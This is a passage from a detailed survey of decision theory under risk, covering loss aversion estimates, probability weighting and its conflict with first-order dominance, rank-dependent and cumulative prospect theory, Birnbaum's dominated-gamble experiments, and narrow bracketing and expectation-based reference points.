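Participants in laboratory experiments also rarely lose their own money, because experimenters usually give them some first and take any losses from that. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates and 94 business students 100 choices each, one of which would be paid out. For the business students, the amounts ran from a loss of $500 to a gain of $500. Most participants behaved as if they subtracted the possible loss from the money they had received and looked only at what they would take home. For someone who thinks this way, the experiment contains only larger and smaller gains. Cumulative prospect theory did better when participants had earned the initial money, but a theory without loss aversion still fitted the choices best.

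This finding concerns the reference point more than the slope of the value function. A person may mind real losses and yet not regard a smaller gift as a loss. Still, an experimenter who wrongly assumes a reference point of zero can get λ wrong, and three-quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues gathered rest on that assumption.

### Preference or mistake

More recently, researchers have disputed why people make these choices. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, argues that much apparent loss aversion is a mistake people make when an option is hard to value, and has little to do with risk or loss.

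Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes with money in them. In the ordinary version, a participant received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes for certain. To measure loss aversion, Oprea put −$10 in half the boxes and a gain of X in the other half, and asked for which values of X participants would prefer the boxes to $0. The ordinary version gives an equal chance of gaining X or losing $10. The mirror pays a certain (X − 10)/2, so anyone who wants more money should accept it whenever X exceeds 10. A participant who refuses it at X = 16, for example, gives up $3.

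The 184 people in the main experiment behaved similarly in both versions. In the lotteries their apparent λ ranged from 1.5 to nearly 2. The pattern was about 80% as strong in the mirrors, even though refusing a profitable mirror didn't avoid a loss. People whose valuations were further off in the mirrors were also further off in the lotteries. When Oprea gave university students more training and five times the stakes, the relative strength of the pattern in the mirrors fell from 80% to 54%.

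Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants also broke first-order dominance (putting a higher value on a plainly worse prospect) 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Random answers can look like loss aversion, as they can on the choice lists that Ert and Erev studied. In a revised version, Banki and colleagues report that participants who probably understood the task valued the mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

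Oprea answered that this result depends on a choice the critics made in their analysis. The dispute is about medians, as Simonsohn (2025) explains in *“Complexity” 2*. Oprea considers medians unstable here, because a small change in the data would overturn the finding, and a poor guide to how people err overall. Simonsohn defends them. In a shorter reply, Oprea also denied having rejected prospect theory. In Oprea's view, the theory has always described behaviour, and the experiment concerns what causes that behaviour.

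Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that Oprea's results support loss aversion and probability weighting, and that complexity helps explain both instead of replacing them.

The fall from 80% to 54% among better-trained students suggests that misunderstanding inflated the results for the mirrors. It doesn't show that misunderstanding explains all of them, and the comparison relies on the minority who passed every check. The dispute is about why people make these choices, so researchers can still use a λ above 1 to predict which gamble people will take. The reason matters more to someone choosing on their behalf, since Oprea argues that policy should not cater to mistakes.

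### How many people are loss-averse

The pooled estimates of the average λ are all above 1, and the lowest is 1.31. When gains and losses have the same exponent, a dominance rule for all loss-averse value functions covers anyone whose λ is at least 1. How widely the rule applies therefore depends on how many people have a λ below 1, not on whether the typical λ is 1.3 or 2.

Most surveys of whole populations have also reported averages, and these are similar to earlier estimates. According to Kobus and colleagues, Blake and colleagues (2021) found loss aversion among men and women in the United Kingdom, at every age, income and level of education. Their preferred estimates of λ range from 1.21 to 2.41. Meissner and colleagues (2023) surveyed eight European countries and found that people weighed losses about twice as much as gains on average, with higher values in France, Italy, Sweden, Germany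 and the United Kingdom than in Poland, Romania and Spain.

Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for each person and got very different results. In 2020 they offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a series of even-chance bets with real stakes. A computer chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. One bet was to win $10 or lose $12, which loses a dollar on average. Among the adults, 60% took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 experts to predict both figures, and the average guesses were 30% for the population and 31% for the students.

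Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for these adults with a longer and a shorter set of questions, and had already used the shorter set with 2,000 other adults in 2015. Across the three sets of results, 57%, 47% and 55% of the adults were "loss-tolerant", meaning that their λ was below 1. The matching figures for students were 32%, 22% and 16%. Eleven earlier studies, mostly of students in laboratories, had also found loss tolerance, in an average of 33% of participants.

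Only 39% of the adults preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students, so a general fondness for gambling does not explain the adults' loss tolerance. When the 2015 sample was questioned again about six months later, 71% of those who had been loss-tolerant still were, which suggests that their answers were not random. In the 2020 survey, loss-tolerant people had also gambled more recently in daily life, held fewer financial assets and suffered more financial shocks, such as losing a job. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning tended to be more loss-averse, which may partly explain why students are a misleading sample.

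The participants played with points that the researchers had given them, which might have made losses feel unreal. But when Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people treat the points this way, it fitted the choices very poorly. They suspect that earlier surveys missed loss tolerance because of the bets they offered. For example, a Dutch survey from 2011 put the median λ at 2.38, but none of its 56 lotteries had a negative average payoff, so participants had no chance to accept an unfavourable bet.

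This evidence comes from one survey programme in one country, and it fits poorly with the finding of Brown and colleagues that λ tends to be higher in general samples than among students. Still, we can interpret the simple bet without a model, and three in five people took it. If the American figures are right, a dominance rule for loss-averse people covers about half the adult population. The other half can disagree with even its simplest rankings. For example, someone who counts each dollar gained as 1 and each dollar lost as 0.8 prefers an even chance of winning or losing $20 to an even chance of winning or losing $10, while the rule ranks the $10 bet higher.

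## Probability weights and first-order dominance

Loss aversion on its own is consistent with first-order dominance, because a loss-averse value function never falls as outcomes improve, however steep it is for losses. (A person who makes several decisions separately can still end up with a dominated combination, but that is a different problem.) The first conflict came from the decision weights that replace probabilities in prospect theory.

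### Why the theory has decision weights

Under expected utility, raising the chance of a prize from 0.99 to 1 should matter as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.11. The economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that the first increase matters far more. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 156 money managers, who chose between payments that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index.

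In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Most of the managers (68%) chose the sure $25,000. The second problem removed the $25,000 for changes below 30 points from both options, so the choice was between $25,000 for any change of at least 30 points and $75,000 for a change above 35. This time 77% chose the $75,000 option. The independence axiom implies that a payment shared by both options cannot affect the choice, yet 53% of the managers switched from the sure $25,000 to the chance of $75,000 when the shared payment was removed. Removing it made the $25,000 uncertain, and these managers seem to have valued certainty highly.

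The 25 students whose answers produced the 1992 estimates also treated small and large probabilities differently. Their median cash value was $14 for a 5% chance of winning $100, and $78 for a 95% chance. For losses, the median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance as bad as losing $84. So people tend to gamble on unlikely gains and insure against unlikely losses, but tend to prefer a smaller certain gain to a likely one and to gamble when a loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

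Tversky and Kahneman described these choices with a weighting function,

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 would leave probabilities as they are. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which give these weights:

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

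Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity, as they do for the value function, but here the two reference points are impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a gain by 10 percentage points adds 0.186 to its weight when the chance goes from 0% to 10%, 0.052 when it goes from 30% to 40%, and 0.288 when it goes from 90% to 100%. They add that the function is unreliable at the extremes, because people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

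### A dominated prospect with the higher score

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky applied the weights to each outcome's own probability. For a prospect that pays x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, the formula was

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y),

where π is the weighting function. They made an exception for prospects that are certain to bring one of two gains or one of two losses. People then count the smaller amount as sure and weight only the chance of the rest, so that V = v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)]. The 1979 paper went no further than two non-zero outcomes. Wakker, in *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*, blames many later misunderstandings on the fact that nobody published the formula for more outcomes until 2023.

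Now compare two prospects. The "single prize" is a 2% chance of $100. The "split prize" is a 1% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $90. The single prize first-order dominates the split prize, because the only difference is that $90 has become $100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that value equals money, and borrow the 1992 weights for gains, since the 1979 paper gave no formula for π. These are 0.0553 for 1% and 0.0811 for 2%. The scores are

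- split prize: 0.0553 × 100 + 0.0553 × 90 = 10.5
- single prize: 0.0811 × 100 = 8.1

The formula gives the worse prospect a higher score by a wide margin, because two separate 1% chances have a combined weight of 0.111, while one 2% chance has a weight of 0.081. The smaller prize would have to fall below about $47 before the single prize scored higher. Loss aversion does not affect the result, since neither prospect involves a loss.

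Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, describes the problem as a sudden jump. As the smaller prize rises from $90 towards $100, the score of the split prize climbs from 10.5 to almost 11.1. But when the last cent brings the smaller prize to $100, the two chances merge into one chance of 2%, and the score drops by more than a quarter, to 8.1.

With many outcomes, the scores become absurd. If a lottery has 100 different prizes between $99 and $100, each with a 1% chance, multiplying each prize by its weight and adding the results gives a score of about 550, more than five times the largest prize.

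### Fishburn's argument

Choosing different weights would not solve the problem. Handa (1977), in *Risk, Probabilities, and a New Theory of Cardinal Utility*, proposed multiplying each amount of money by a weight that depends on its own probability and adding the results. Fishburn (1978) replied in *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"* that any such formula must sometimes favour a dominated prospect, unless the weights equal the probabilities.

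Suppose a prospect gives a prize x with probability p + q, and we change it to give x with probability p and a slightly smaller prize with probability q. This change makes the prospect worse. But if π(p) + π(q) is larger than π(p + q), it raises the prospect's score as long as the reduction in the prize is small enough. Avoiding this requires π(p) + π(q) ≤ π(p + q).

Suppose the second prize is slightly larger than x. This split makes the prospect better, but if π(p) + π(q) is smaller than π(p + q), the score still falls if the increase is small enough. With the 1992 weights, an even chance of $100 or $101 would score about 85, against 100 for a sure $100. Avoiding this requires π(p) + π(q) ≥ π(p + q).

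Together, the two conditions mean that the weights of any two probabilities must add up to the weight of their sum. A certainty has a weight of 1 and consists of n chances of 1/n each, so each chance must have a weight of 1/n. A probability of m/n must then have a weight of m/n. Since the weights never fall as the probability rises, each irrational probability must also equal its weight, so π(p) = p for every p.

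(The exception in the 1979 theory provides only a small escape. It removes the cases in which p and q add up to 1, so the argument shows only that weights below certainty must be proportional to probability. Their common multiple could not exceed 1, so people could not overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory requires.)

Many economists considered this a fatal objection to weighting single probabilities. Machina wrote in 1983 that such a theory was "unacceptable as a descriptive or analytical model of behavior".

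### Discarding dominated options first

Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem in 1979 and dealt with it by dividing a choice into two stages. In the editing stage, people simplify the options. They describe outcomes as gains or losses, combine equal outcomes by adding their probabilities, drop parts that the options share, and round awkward numbers. They also look for dominated options and discard any they notice. In the second stage, they use the formula to compare the remaining options.

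Someone choosing between the single prize and the split prize would probably see that the single prize is better without calculating a score. People can still choose a dominated option if its inferiority is hard to spot. Allowing for this may be a strength in a theory of how people actually choose, and Kahneman and Tversky did not claim that people always respect dominance.

The Australian economist John Quiggin objected that the editing stage makes preferences go round in a circle. The prizes above provide an example if we add a sure $9, which scores 9:

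- The person chooses the single prize over the split prize, because they notice the dominance.
- They choose the split prize over the sure $9, because 10.5 is more than 9.
- They choose the sure $9 over the single prize, because 9 is more than 8.1.

The sure $9 does not dominate either gamble, and neither gamble dominates it, so editing does not affect the last two choices. This person would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the original prospect, having lost the fees. *A theory of anticipated utility* (Quiggin, 1982) called such cycles an "undesirable result". The same construction works for any noticeable violation of dominance, because there is usually a third prospect with a score between the other two.

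Another possible fix, which Tversky and Kahneman mention, is to rescale the weights so that they always add up to 1. This prevents absurd totals like the 550 above, but not all violations of dominance, so the theory would still need the editing stage.

### Weighting the chance of doing at least as well

Quiggin's solution was to change which probabilities people weight. In a rank-dependent theory, a person ranks the outcomes from best to worst and weights the probability of getting each outcome *or something better*. The decision weight of an outcome is the amount it adds to this total:

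decision weight of x = w[P(x or better)] − w[P(better than x)].

For the split prize, the chance of $100 or better is 1%, so the $100 has a decision weight of w(0.01) = 0.0553. The chance of $90 or better is 2%, so the $90 has a decision weight of w(0.02) − w(0.01) = 0.0258. The split prize now scores 5.53 + 2.32, or about 7.9, while the single prize still scores 8.1, so the better prospect ranks higher without any editing. The jump also disappears, because the score of the split prize rises smoothly to 8.1 as the smaller prize approaches $100.

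In Wakker's picture, a prospect is a row of columns, each as tall as its outcome and as wide as its probability. The expected payoff is the total area. Ordinary utility changes the height of each column. Older theories of probability weighting changed the width of each column separately, whereas Quiggin's theory changes the distance from the left end of the row to each column's right edge. The total width then stays the same because the weights add up to w(1) = 1.

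With the 1992 function, a 1% chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.055. If the person also has a 50% chance of something better, the same 1% adds only about 0.005. People therefore overweight unlikely outcomes that are extreme, such as a jackpot, rather than all unlikely outcomes.

Weighting the chance of an outcome *or something worse* would work equally well. Wakker explains that replacing w(p) with 1 − w(1 − p) makes the two methods produce identical rankings. Quiggin had also derived the theory from axioms. Some readers questioned the mathematics, and Quiggin and Wakker (1994) found in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* that a minor change to the axioms was enough to correct it.

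### Separate weights for gains and losses

Quiggin's theory has no reference point. Tversky and Kahneman combined its method of weighting with gains and losses in 1992, and called the result cumulative prospect theory. For gains, they weight the probability of doing at least as well. For losses, they use a different function and weight the probability of doing at least as badly:

- for a gain x: w⁺[P(x or better)] − w⁺[P(better than x)]
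- for a loss x: w⁻[P(x or worse)] − w⁻[P(worse than x)]

Decision weights are calculated separately for gains and losses, in each case starting from the most extreme outcome and working towards zero. The value of a prospect is the sum, over all outcomes, of v(x) times the outcome's decision weight.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. If the number is even, the player wins that many dollars, and if it is odd, the player loses that many. Each outcome has a probability of 0.167. With the median 1992 estimates for the value and weighting functions, the calculation is as follows:

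| Outcome | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $6 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| Win $4 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| Win $2 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| Lose $1 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| Lose $3 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| Lose $5 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4, so this person turns the game down, although it pays 50 cents on average. The best and worst outcomes have more weight than their probabilities, and the outcomes in between have less. The six weights add up to 0.875. They would add up to 1 if the outcomes were all gains or all losses, but they need not in a mixed prospect, because one function gives the weights for gains and another gives the weights for losses.

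Quiggin used a single function for the whole range of outcomes. Under his theory, if the weight of an even chance of a gain is below one half, the weight of an even chance of a loss must be above one half. All 25 students had weights below one half for both, so their answers fitted the 1979 assumption of equal weights for gains and losses better than they fitted Quiggin's rule.

When the probability weighting function is the same for gains and losses, the 1979 and 1992 theories agree on every prospect with two outcomes and on mixed prospects with three. An even chance of winning or losing money therefore has the same value in both theories, so the dispute about dominance does not affect the simplest evidence for loss aversion.

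### Why dominance now holds

The proof resembles the one for expected utility. If F is the distribution function of a prospect, its value in cumulative prospect theory is

V = ∫ v′(x) w⁺(1 − F(x)) dx over gains − ∫ v′(x) w⁻(F(x)) dx over losses.

Each small step up the scale of gains is weighted by w(p), where p is the chance of getting past that step. For the split prize, the first $90 has weight w(0.02) and the last $10 has weight w(0.01), which again gives a score of 7.9. For the single prize, all $100 has weight w(0.02). The single prize's score minus the split prize's is 10 × [w(0.02) − w(0.01)], which cannot be negative if w is increasing.

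The general case works in the same way. If A dominates B, then at every level of gain A has at least as large a chance of exceeding it, so the first integral is at least as large for A. At every level of loss, A has no larger a chance of doing that badly or worse, so the amount subtracted is no larger. A therefore scores at least as high as B. The argument needs v, w⁺ and w⁻ to be non-decreasing, and nothing else. Loss aversion, the S shape and the particular form of the weighting function make no difference to it. (Second-order rules are more demanding, because there the shape of the weighting function matters too.)

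For this reason, Vaidanis and Kountouris describe cumulative weighting as the critical change from the 1979 theory, and later versions have kept it. In *Third-generation prospect theory*, Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008) allow the reference point to be uncertain. But their rank-dependent weights preserve a form of dominance that takes account of which outcome occurs in each state of the world.

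One oddity of the repair is that a tiny change in an outcome can sharply alter its decision weight if the outcome's rank changes, while a huge change has no effect on the weight if the ranking stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman also admitted that the new theory could no longer explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see.

### Birnbaum's dominated gambles

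The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a way to produce such choices on demand. The recipe starts with a simple gamble, a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Splitting the $12 branch and raising half of it to $14 makes the gamble better. Splitting the $96 branch and lowering a small part of it to $90 makes the gamble worse. This gives two gambles:

- better: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
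- worse: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, gave 100 undergraduates this choice and three others like it, scattered among more than a hundred other choices. In this choice, 73 students chose the worse gamble. In the other three, 61, 73 and 73 did, for an average of 70% across the four. The students also offered an average of $7.98 to have the worse gamble instead of the better one.

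Carelessness cannot explain this. If all 100 students had picked at random, they would have chosen the worse gamble only half the time, and about 6 of them would have chosen it all four times, whereas 41 actually did. When the dominance was obvious, because the gambles differed only in one prize or in the chance of a better prize, the same students chose the worse gamble only 4% of the time.

No rank-dependent theory, whatever its weighting function, allows a preference for the worse gamble, which 70% of the students chose. Birnbaum and Navarrete trace this to three properties that all such theories share. Raising a prize improves a gamble, preferences are transitive, and splitting a branch into two branches with the same prize doesn't change a gamble's value. Together, these imply that the better gamble is preferred to the simple gamble and the simple gamble to the worse one, so the better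 gamble must be preferred to the worse one. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the better gamble is worth $70.27 and the worse one $69.73. The 1979 formula, which weights each probability separately, would have predicted the students' mistake. If we extend it to three outcomes and let value equal money, the worse gamble scores 76.8 and the better one 71.7.

The students also violated another implication of cumulative prospect theory. A relatively safe gamble offers a 10% chance of $44, a 10% chance of $40 and otherwise $2, while a riskier one offers a 10% chance of $98, a 10% chance of $10 and otherwise $2. If we raise the $2 to $10 in both, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, so anyone who preferred the safe gamble should still prefer it. Raising the safe gamble's $40 to $44 as well can only make it more attractive. The choice is then between a 20% chance of $44 and a 10%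 chance of $98, with $10 otherwise. Under cumulative prospect theory, some people may switch from the risky gamble to the safe one, but nobody should switch from the safe gamble to the risky one. Among the 100 students, 31 switched from safe to risky and 12 from risky to safe. Over all 27 tests of this kind, there were 662 switches that violated the theory and 426 that it permitted.

### Birnbaum's rival model

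Birnbaum's theory predicted the dominated choices before the experiment, which is stronger evidence for it than explaining such a strange result afterwards would be. In the theory, the value of a gamble is a weighted average of its prizes, and each weight depends on the probability of the branch and on whether its prize is the lowest, middle or highest. With estimates that Birnbaum had already published, the theory gives a value of $56.99 for the better gamble and $63.23 for the worse one.

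Birnbaum later preferred a related model called TAX, because the first one failed a different test. In TAX, each branch starts with a weight of p^0.7, where p is its probability. For a gamble with three prizes, the model then moves a quarter of each branch's starting weight to every branch with a lower prize. The gamble's value is the average of its prizes, using these new weights.

Splitting matters in this model because two small branches start with more weight than one large branch, and each receives its own transfer. The chance of a low prize is 10% in both gambles, but the $12 and $14 branches in the better gamble together have 60% of the total weight, while the $12 branch in the worse gamble has 37%. Under the model, the better gamble is worth about $46 and the worse one about $63.

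Birnbaum and Navarrete also fitted TAX and cumulative prospect theory to each student's choices, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and TAX fitted better for most students. The comparison favours TAX somewhat, because the experimenters had picked gambles on which theories of its type disagree with cumulative prospect theory. It is weaker evidence of how the models would compare on ordinary choices.

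### How much depends on the display

A display that lets people compare the gambles branch by branch removes most of the mistakes. Suppose we write Birnbaum's two gambles with the same four probabilities:

| Chance | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| Worse gamble | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

The gambles are the same as before, but now the better one has at least as good a prize in every column. When Birnbaum presented them this way in later experiments, only a small minority chose the worse gamble. Drawing the original, unsplit gambles as graphs did not have this effect, so how the branches are divided seems to matter more than whether people see numbers or graphs.

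Tversky and Kahneman had reported a similar case in 1986, with marbles drawn from an urn. In both options, 90% of the marbles were white and paid nothing. The others were as follows:

- better option: 7% red (win $45), 1% green (lose $10), 2% yellow (lose $15)
- worse option: 6% red (win $45), 1% green (win $30), 3% yellow (lose $15)

The worse option looks attractive if people compare the options colour by colour, since red and yellow pay the same in both and green pays more in the worse one. But the mix of colours differs between the options. According to Birnbaum and Navarrete, 58% of 124 people chose the worse option, which is not reliably more than half. The results were very different when every colour paid at least as much in the better option as in the worse one.

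These results are stronger evidence against dominance as a prediction of what people choose than as advice about what they should choose. People hardly ever choose the worse gamble when they can see that it is worse, so most of them presumably accept the principle. But they often fail to notice dominance on their own, and real choices between insurance policies or investments are seldom presented with the matching branches that make it easy to see.

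### Recent tests

Birnbaum's experiments used gambles designed to expose one weakness. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger (2020) tested rank dependence more directly. They took gambles with three prizes, raised one prize slightly, and asked how far a second could fall, with the third fixed, before the person no longer preferred the new gamble. Under cumulative prospect theory, the answer should depend noticeably on whether the third prize is above or below the raised prize, because the ranks and therefore the decision weights differ. The answers hardly differed, although the same people distorted probabilities. Bernheim and Sprenger also did not find the violations of dominance that the 1979 formula predicts. They suggested that people weight single probabilities and also dislike gambles with many different outcomes.

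Wakker and three colleagues replied that the task had led people to use shortcuts that reveal little about their preferences, and that earlier experiments with better procedures had confirmed rank dependence. Neither version of prospect theory explains all the evidence. The 1979 formula predicts Birnbaum's result but also mistakes that people do not seem to make. The 1992 formula rules out mistakes that people reliably make.

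Most earlier experiments had tested only the independence axiom. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together to see which ones people violate most. They tested each participant separately and did not assume a particular formula. For the vast majority of participants, departures from independence were small compared with departures from first-order dominance, from complete and transitive preferences, or from both. Quiggin's theory and cumulative prospect theory give up independence to keep dominance and transitivity. If these results hold more widely, both theories give up the axiom that people violate least.

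## How reference points lead to dominated choices

Cumulative prospect theory respects first-order dominance when a person judges one prospect at a time against a fixed reference point. But people often face several decisions at once, and the reference point can change with what they choose. Either condition can lead someone to choose a dominated prospect, even if they weight probabilities correctly.

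### Two decisions on one page

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two hypothetical decisions and asked them to read both before choosing.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
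| Second | D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

An S-shaped value function can explain both majorities. If we take the probabilities at face value, the 1992 formula gives A a value of 124 and B 109, while C has a value of −762 and D −737. Neither decision mixes gains with losses, so loss aversion makes no difference. (The 1992 probability weights would raise B to 127, just above A, so the first choice is a close one on those estimates.)

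Combined, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C therefore dominate A and D, because the probabilities are the same and each outcome is $10 better. Yet 73% of the students chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose B and C.

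The pattern persisted with real money. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50, added a third decision with only gains so that nobody would lose overall, and told 126 new participants that one in ten of them would play for real. This time 60% chose A and D, and 6% chose B and C.

Economists call this habit of making each decision as if it were the only one "narrow bracketing." A broad bracketer compares combinations of choices instead. Tversky and Kahneman thought people usually consider only the direct consequences of an act because doing so takes less effort, and because pleasure and pain respond more to changes than to steady states.

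### Who can end up with a dominated pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that similar examples exist for almost every narrow bracketer, so the result is not limited to the numbers chosen here.

Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person considers as good as the gamble. Suppose that adding the same sum to every outcome of some gamble changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium by more than δ dollars. Then there are two decisions, with independent gambles, in which this person's combined choices leave them δ dollars worse off than another available combination with the same risk.

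The proof uses the two versions of the gamble, before and after adding the sum. Given a choice between the version with the higher risk premium and a sure amount slightly above its certainty equivalent, the person takes the sure amount. Given a choice between the other version and a sure amount slightly below its certainty equivalent, they take the gamble. They have paid almost the higher premium to avoid the risk, when they could have avoided it for slightly more than the lower one. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and more money, by almost the full difference between the two premiums.

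Tversky and Kahneman's gambles fit this recipe because B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome. Under the 1992 value function, again without probability weighting, B has a certainty equivalent of $207 and a risk premium of $43. D has a certainty equivalent of −$721 and a risk premium of −$29, which is negative because the person likes this risk. The premiums differ by $72, so different sure amounts could have cost this person almost $72 instead of $10.

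People are sure to avoid dominated pairs only if their risk premium stays the same when every outcome rises by the same sum. Under expected utility, this requires a linear or exponential utility function, a family known as constant absolute risk aversion. Everyone else can choose a dominated pair, including people who have no reference point and are risk averse throughout. Their loss may be trivial, though. For someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, the risk premiums for B and D differ by only about one cent. Under prospect theory, the mistake is expensive because attitudes to risk change sharply around the reference point.

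Rabin and Weizsäcker also considered partial narrow bracketing, in which people care mostly about their total winnings but give some weight to each decision on its own. If their value function is outside the safe family, some pair of decisions will lead them to a dominated combination, however small that weight is.

### What people did in the experiments

To see how often this happens, Rabin and Weizsäcker recruited 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for coming, hoping that any losses would then feel like losses of their own money. Participants faced Tversky and Kahneman's decisions, with the amounts scaled down so that $240 became £2.40.

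| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small amounts, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small amounts, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Amounts 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small amounts, real money, combinations already added up | 45 | 0% |

The first two shares do not differ reliably, so paying people had no clear effect. The 28% is well below the 60% in Tversky and Kahneman's paid version, but it fell to zero when only the display changed and participants chose among the same four combinations for the same stakes. This is good evidence that bracketing caused these choices.

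Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave hypothetical decisions to a representative sample of American adults. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, 66% chose the dominated combination when they saw two separate decisions, and 6% did when they saw the combinations. In a new problem with 50-50 gambles, showing the combinations reduced the share from 40% to 3%.

Another new problem involved loss aversion. The first decision was whether to accept an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. The second was between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first bet and gambling in the second decision gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. Accepting the first bet and taking the sure loss gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100, which is plainly better. About half the respondents chose the worse combination. But 29% still chose it when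 shown all four combinations added up, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this. Narrow bracketing can therefore explain only some of the dominated choices in this problem.

People who answered three mathematical questions correctly chose dominated combinations slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How many people bracket narrowly

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of people in the survey bracketed narrowly, assuming that everyone had the same value function and was either a completely narrow or a completely broad bracketer. Their data also support a calculation with weaker assumptions. Two groups faced the same 16 combinations of choices, divided into decisions in different ways. Broad bracketers would ignore the division, so they should have chosen each combination as often in one group as in the other. Given how much the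 groups' choices differed, broad bracketers who prefer more money to less could have made at most 33% of them.

Neither figure comes from a direct test of narrow bracketing. A person who chooses A and D cannot be a broad bracketer, but one who chooses A and C could be either broad or narrow, and no pair of choices in these problems can rule out narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments whose results could contradict either theory. Participants made linked choices about investing, sharing money with others, and shopping for fictitious goods. The experimenters repeated the same part of a decision while changing the other parts, so they could check whether people treated it in isolation.

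Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, while many fitted neither exactly. After allowing for how much behaviour each theory rules out, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants and broad bracketing 13%. The 89% may therefore be somewhat too high, but narrow bracketing is still the more common habit.

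Judging each bet separately also makes loss aversion visible. Someone who combined every small bet with all the other risks in their life would rarely find that the bet turned an overall gain into an overall loss, so they would be close to risk-neutral about it, whatever their λ. People who refuse small, favourable bets in experiments must therefore mostly be judging those bets separately.

If one prospect first-order dominates another, it still does after we add the same independent prospect to both. But a ranking that depends on gains and losses can change. Everyone who is loss-averse likes an even chance of winning or losing $10 at least as much as the same bet with $20. If we add a sure gain of $100 to both bets, the choice is between an even chance of $90 or $110 and an even chance of $80 or $120. A loss-averse person whose value function is x² for gains now prefers the larger bet. A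 planner who uses such a ranking therefore has to decide first which gains and losses to combine.

### Expectations as the reference point

A person who considers all their decisions together can still reject a dominant prospect if their reference point depends on what they choose. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) proposed that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 would experience $40,000 as a loss, even if they had earned less before. As evidence, Kőszegi and Rabin cite the game show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants who had just received bad news turned down better offers than other contestants did.

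In their theory, money also has value of its own, apart from any feeling of gain or loss. For modest amounts, an outcome w with a reference point r is worth

w + η(w − r) if w is at least r, and w − ηλ(r − w) if w is below r.

Here η is the weight on gains and losses, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. If people are unsure what they will get, their reference point is all the possible outcomes. They compare the actual outcome with each possible one and average the comparisons, weighting each by its probability. Someone who receives $50 from a gamble that could also have paid $0 or $100 feels a gain relative to the $0 and a loss relative to the $100.

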